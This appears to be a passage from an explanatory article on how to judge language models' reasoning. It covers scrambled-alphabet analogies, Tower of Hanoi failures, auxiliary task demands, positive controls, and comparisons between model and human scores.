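| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
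| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in Webb's study had averaged 51.5% at a distance of two. GPT-5.4's scores make a general difficulty with unfamiliar alphabets unlikely, at least in that model. But Long and colleagues used only one alphabet and took the problems from a benchmark that was already public. Testing GPT-5.4 on a few newly scrambled alphabets would show whether it had benefited from seeing this one before.

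### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A child who understands a question may still answer it wrongly because answering requires too much memory. Psychologists call such requirements auxiliary task demands, and counting was one of them in the analogy problems.

Language models show the same effect. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found that more demanding test methods lowered scores, especially for small models and those with little training. A demanding format can therefore make a small model seem to lack an ability that a larger one has, even if the two differ mainly in how well they handle the format.

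The distinction applies to successes too, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out, since a model may have used shortcuts. A failure counts against an ability only if positive controls show that the task's other requirements were manageable:

| Requirement | Positive control | Result in the two disputes |
|---|---|---|
| The problem has a solution | Solve it with a conventional program | River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three had none |
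| The answer fits | Count the tokens in a correct answer, or ask for it in parts | A 15-disk Hanoi answer could not fit; an 8-disk answer could, and asking for parts did not prevent failure |
| The instructions are clear | Ask simple questions about the rules | Models could usually name neighbouring letters in a scrambled alphabet |
| The model has the other skills it needs | Test each skill separately | GPT-4 could not measure the distance between letters |
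| The scoring accepts good answers | Score answers that follow other valid rules | Some answers marked wrong followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example |

The last row also applies to people. Suppose x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. The two rules can give different answers for a new string, and only the intended rule's answer counts as correct. Webb and colleagues found that 38% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

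A positive control must also require as much work as the real task. A model that makes 20 correct Hanoi moves out of 20 has shown that it can use the format, but it could still get 1% of moves wrong, enough to cause an error in most 255-move answers.

Evaluators also have to decide which of a test's demands are auxiliary, and this depends on the claim being tested. Writing out 1,023 moves is auxiliary if the claim is that a model knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, but essential if the claim is that it can be trusted to carry out a procedure of that length. Much of the argument about the Apple study was between people who had different claims in mind.

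### Comparing models with people

Evaluators can use human scores as a positive control, to check that a problem is reasonable. Hodel and West did this for their altered problems, but did not treat the scores as evidence about GPT-3's ability. As an example, they said that adults would outperform children on such problems even though children can reason by analogy.

Comparing people with models is only fair if both face similar demands. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a grammar study in which people did better than models but had received more context. Hodel and West's study had a smaller mismatch. The students saw an example problem that introduced the new alphabet, while GPT-3's prompt only listed it. Human scores also depend on who takes part. Hodel and West's students did well with letters two places apart, but Webb's online participants got only about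 half of such problems right.

People also find reasoning harder when the content is unfamiliar or implausible. For example, many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, even though it does not follow. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that language models also reason better when the content supports the logic. An effect of content on a model's score therefore does not show that the model cannot reason, unless we would say the same of people.

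Some of these errors do not come from unfamiliarity. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on findings from policy research and found that they did worse when the right answer was counterintuitive, however often other researchers had cited the original study. In one famous case, parents collected their children late more often after a daycare centre introduced fines for lateness. The models got this case right only 39% of the time. Reasoning step by step also helped less on counterintuitive cases.

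The similarity between people and models has limits. On Lewis and Mitchell's simple problems, a new alphabet hardly affected people but sharply lowered the models' scores. On more complex problems, both did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet, so those results are weak evidence about whether people or models reason more robustly. People and models may also make the same mistake for different reasons.

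### Excuses and moving criteria

Sceptics complain that defenders of language models blame the test for every failure, saying that the output limit was too short, the prompt was bad, or the task required counting. If defenders can always do this, no result could show that a model lacks an ability.

Defenders complain that sceptics change the criterion after every success. When models did well on ordinary problems, sceptics asked for altered ones. Now that some models solve altered analogies, and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matches the best conventional planners on tasks with random names, sceptics can ask for different rules or longer problems. If every success counts as memorisation or a shortcut, no result could show that a model can reason.

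Both complaints are sometimes justified. An explanation for a failure is worth taking seriously if it predicts something its supporters did not already know. The counting explanation predicted that GPT-4 would be bad at measuring distances and would recover with code, and both predictions were correct. OpenAI's claim that discarded reasoning had held back its ARC-AGI-3 scores also passed such a test. The output-limit explanation predicted that models would solve eight-disk Hanoi if they could answer in parts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

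A demand for a harder test is similarly reasonable if the old test left open a specific alternative explanation for success. Hodel and West had good reason to scramble the alphabet, because similar problems in the ordinary alphabet were available online. Sceptics would have much less reason to dismiss success on problems in a newly scrambled alphabet just because the model had read about alphabets.

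The defenders' view of analogies would be hard to sustain if a model measured distances in new alphabets almost perfectly but still failed the analogies, even with clear instructions and scoring that accepted alternative rules. Some researchers also cite evidence from inside models. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) describes parts of a network that convert words or letters into abstract variables, find the pattern among the variables, and convert the result back. The defenders' case would be weaker if switching off these parts did not affect how well the model solved analogies in new alphabets.

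The sceptics' view would be hard to defend if a model, without using code, did as well in dozens of alphabets scrambled after its release as in the ordinary one, and if moving the blank or reordering the answers no longer affected its performance. GPT-5.4 has come close to meeting the first condition, but so far in only one scrambled alphabet.
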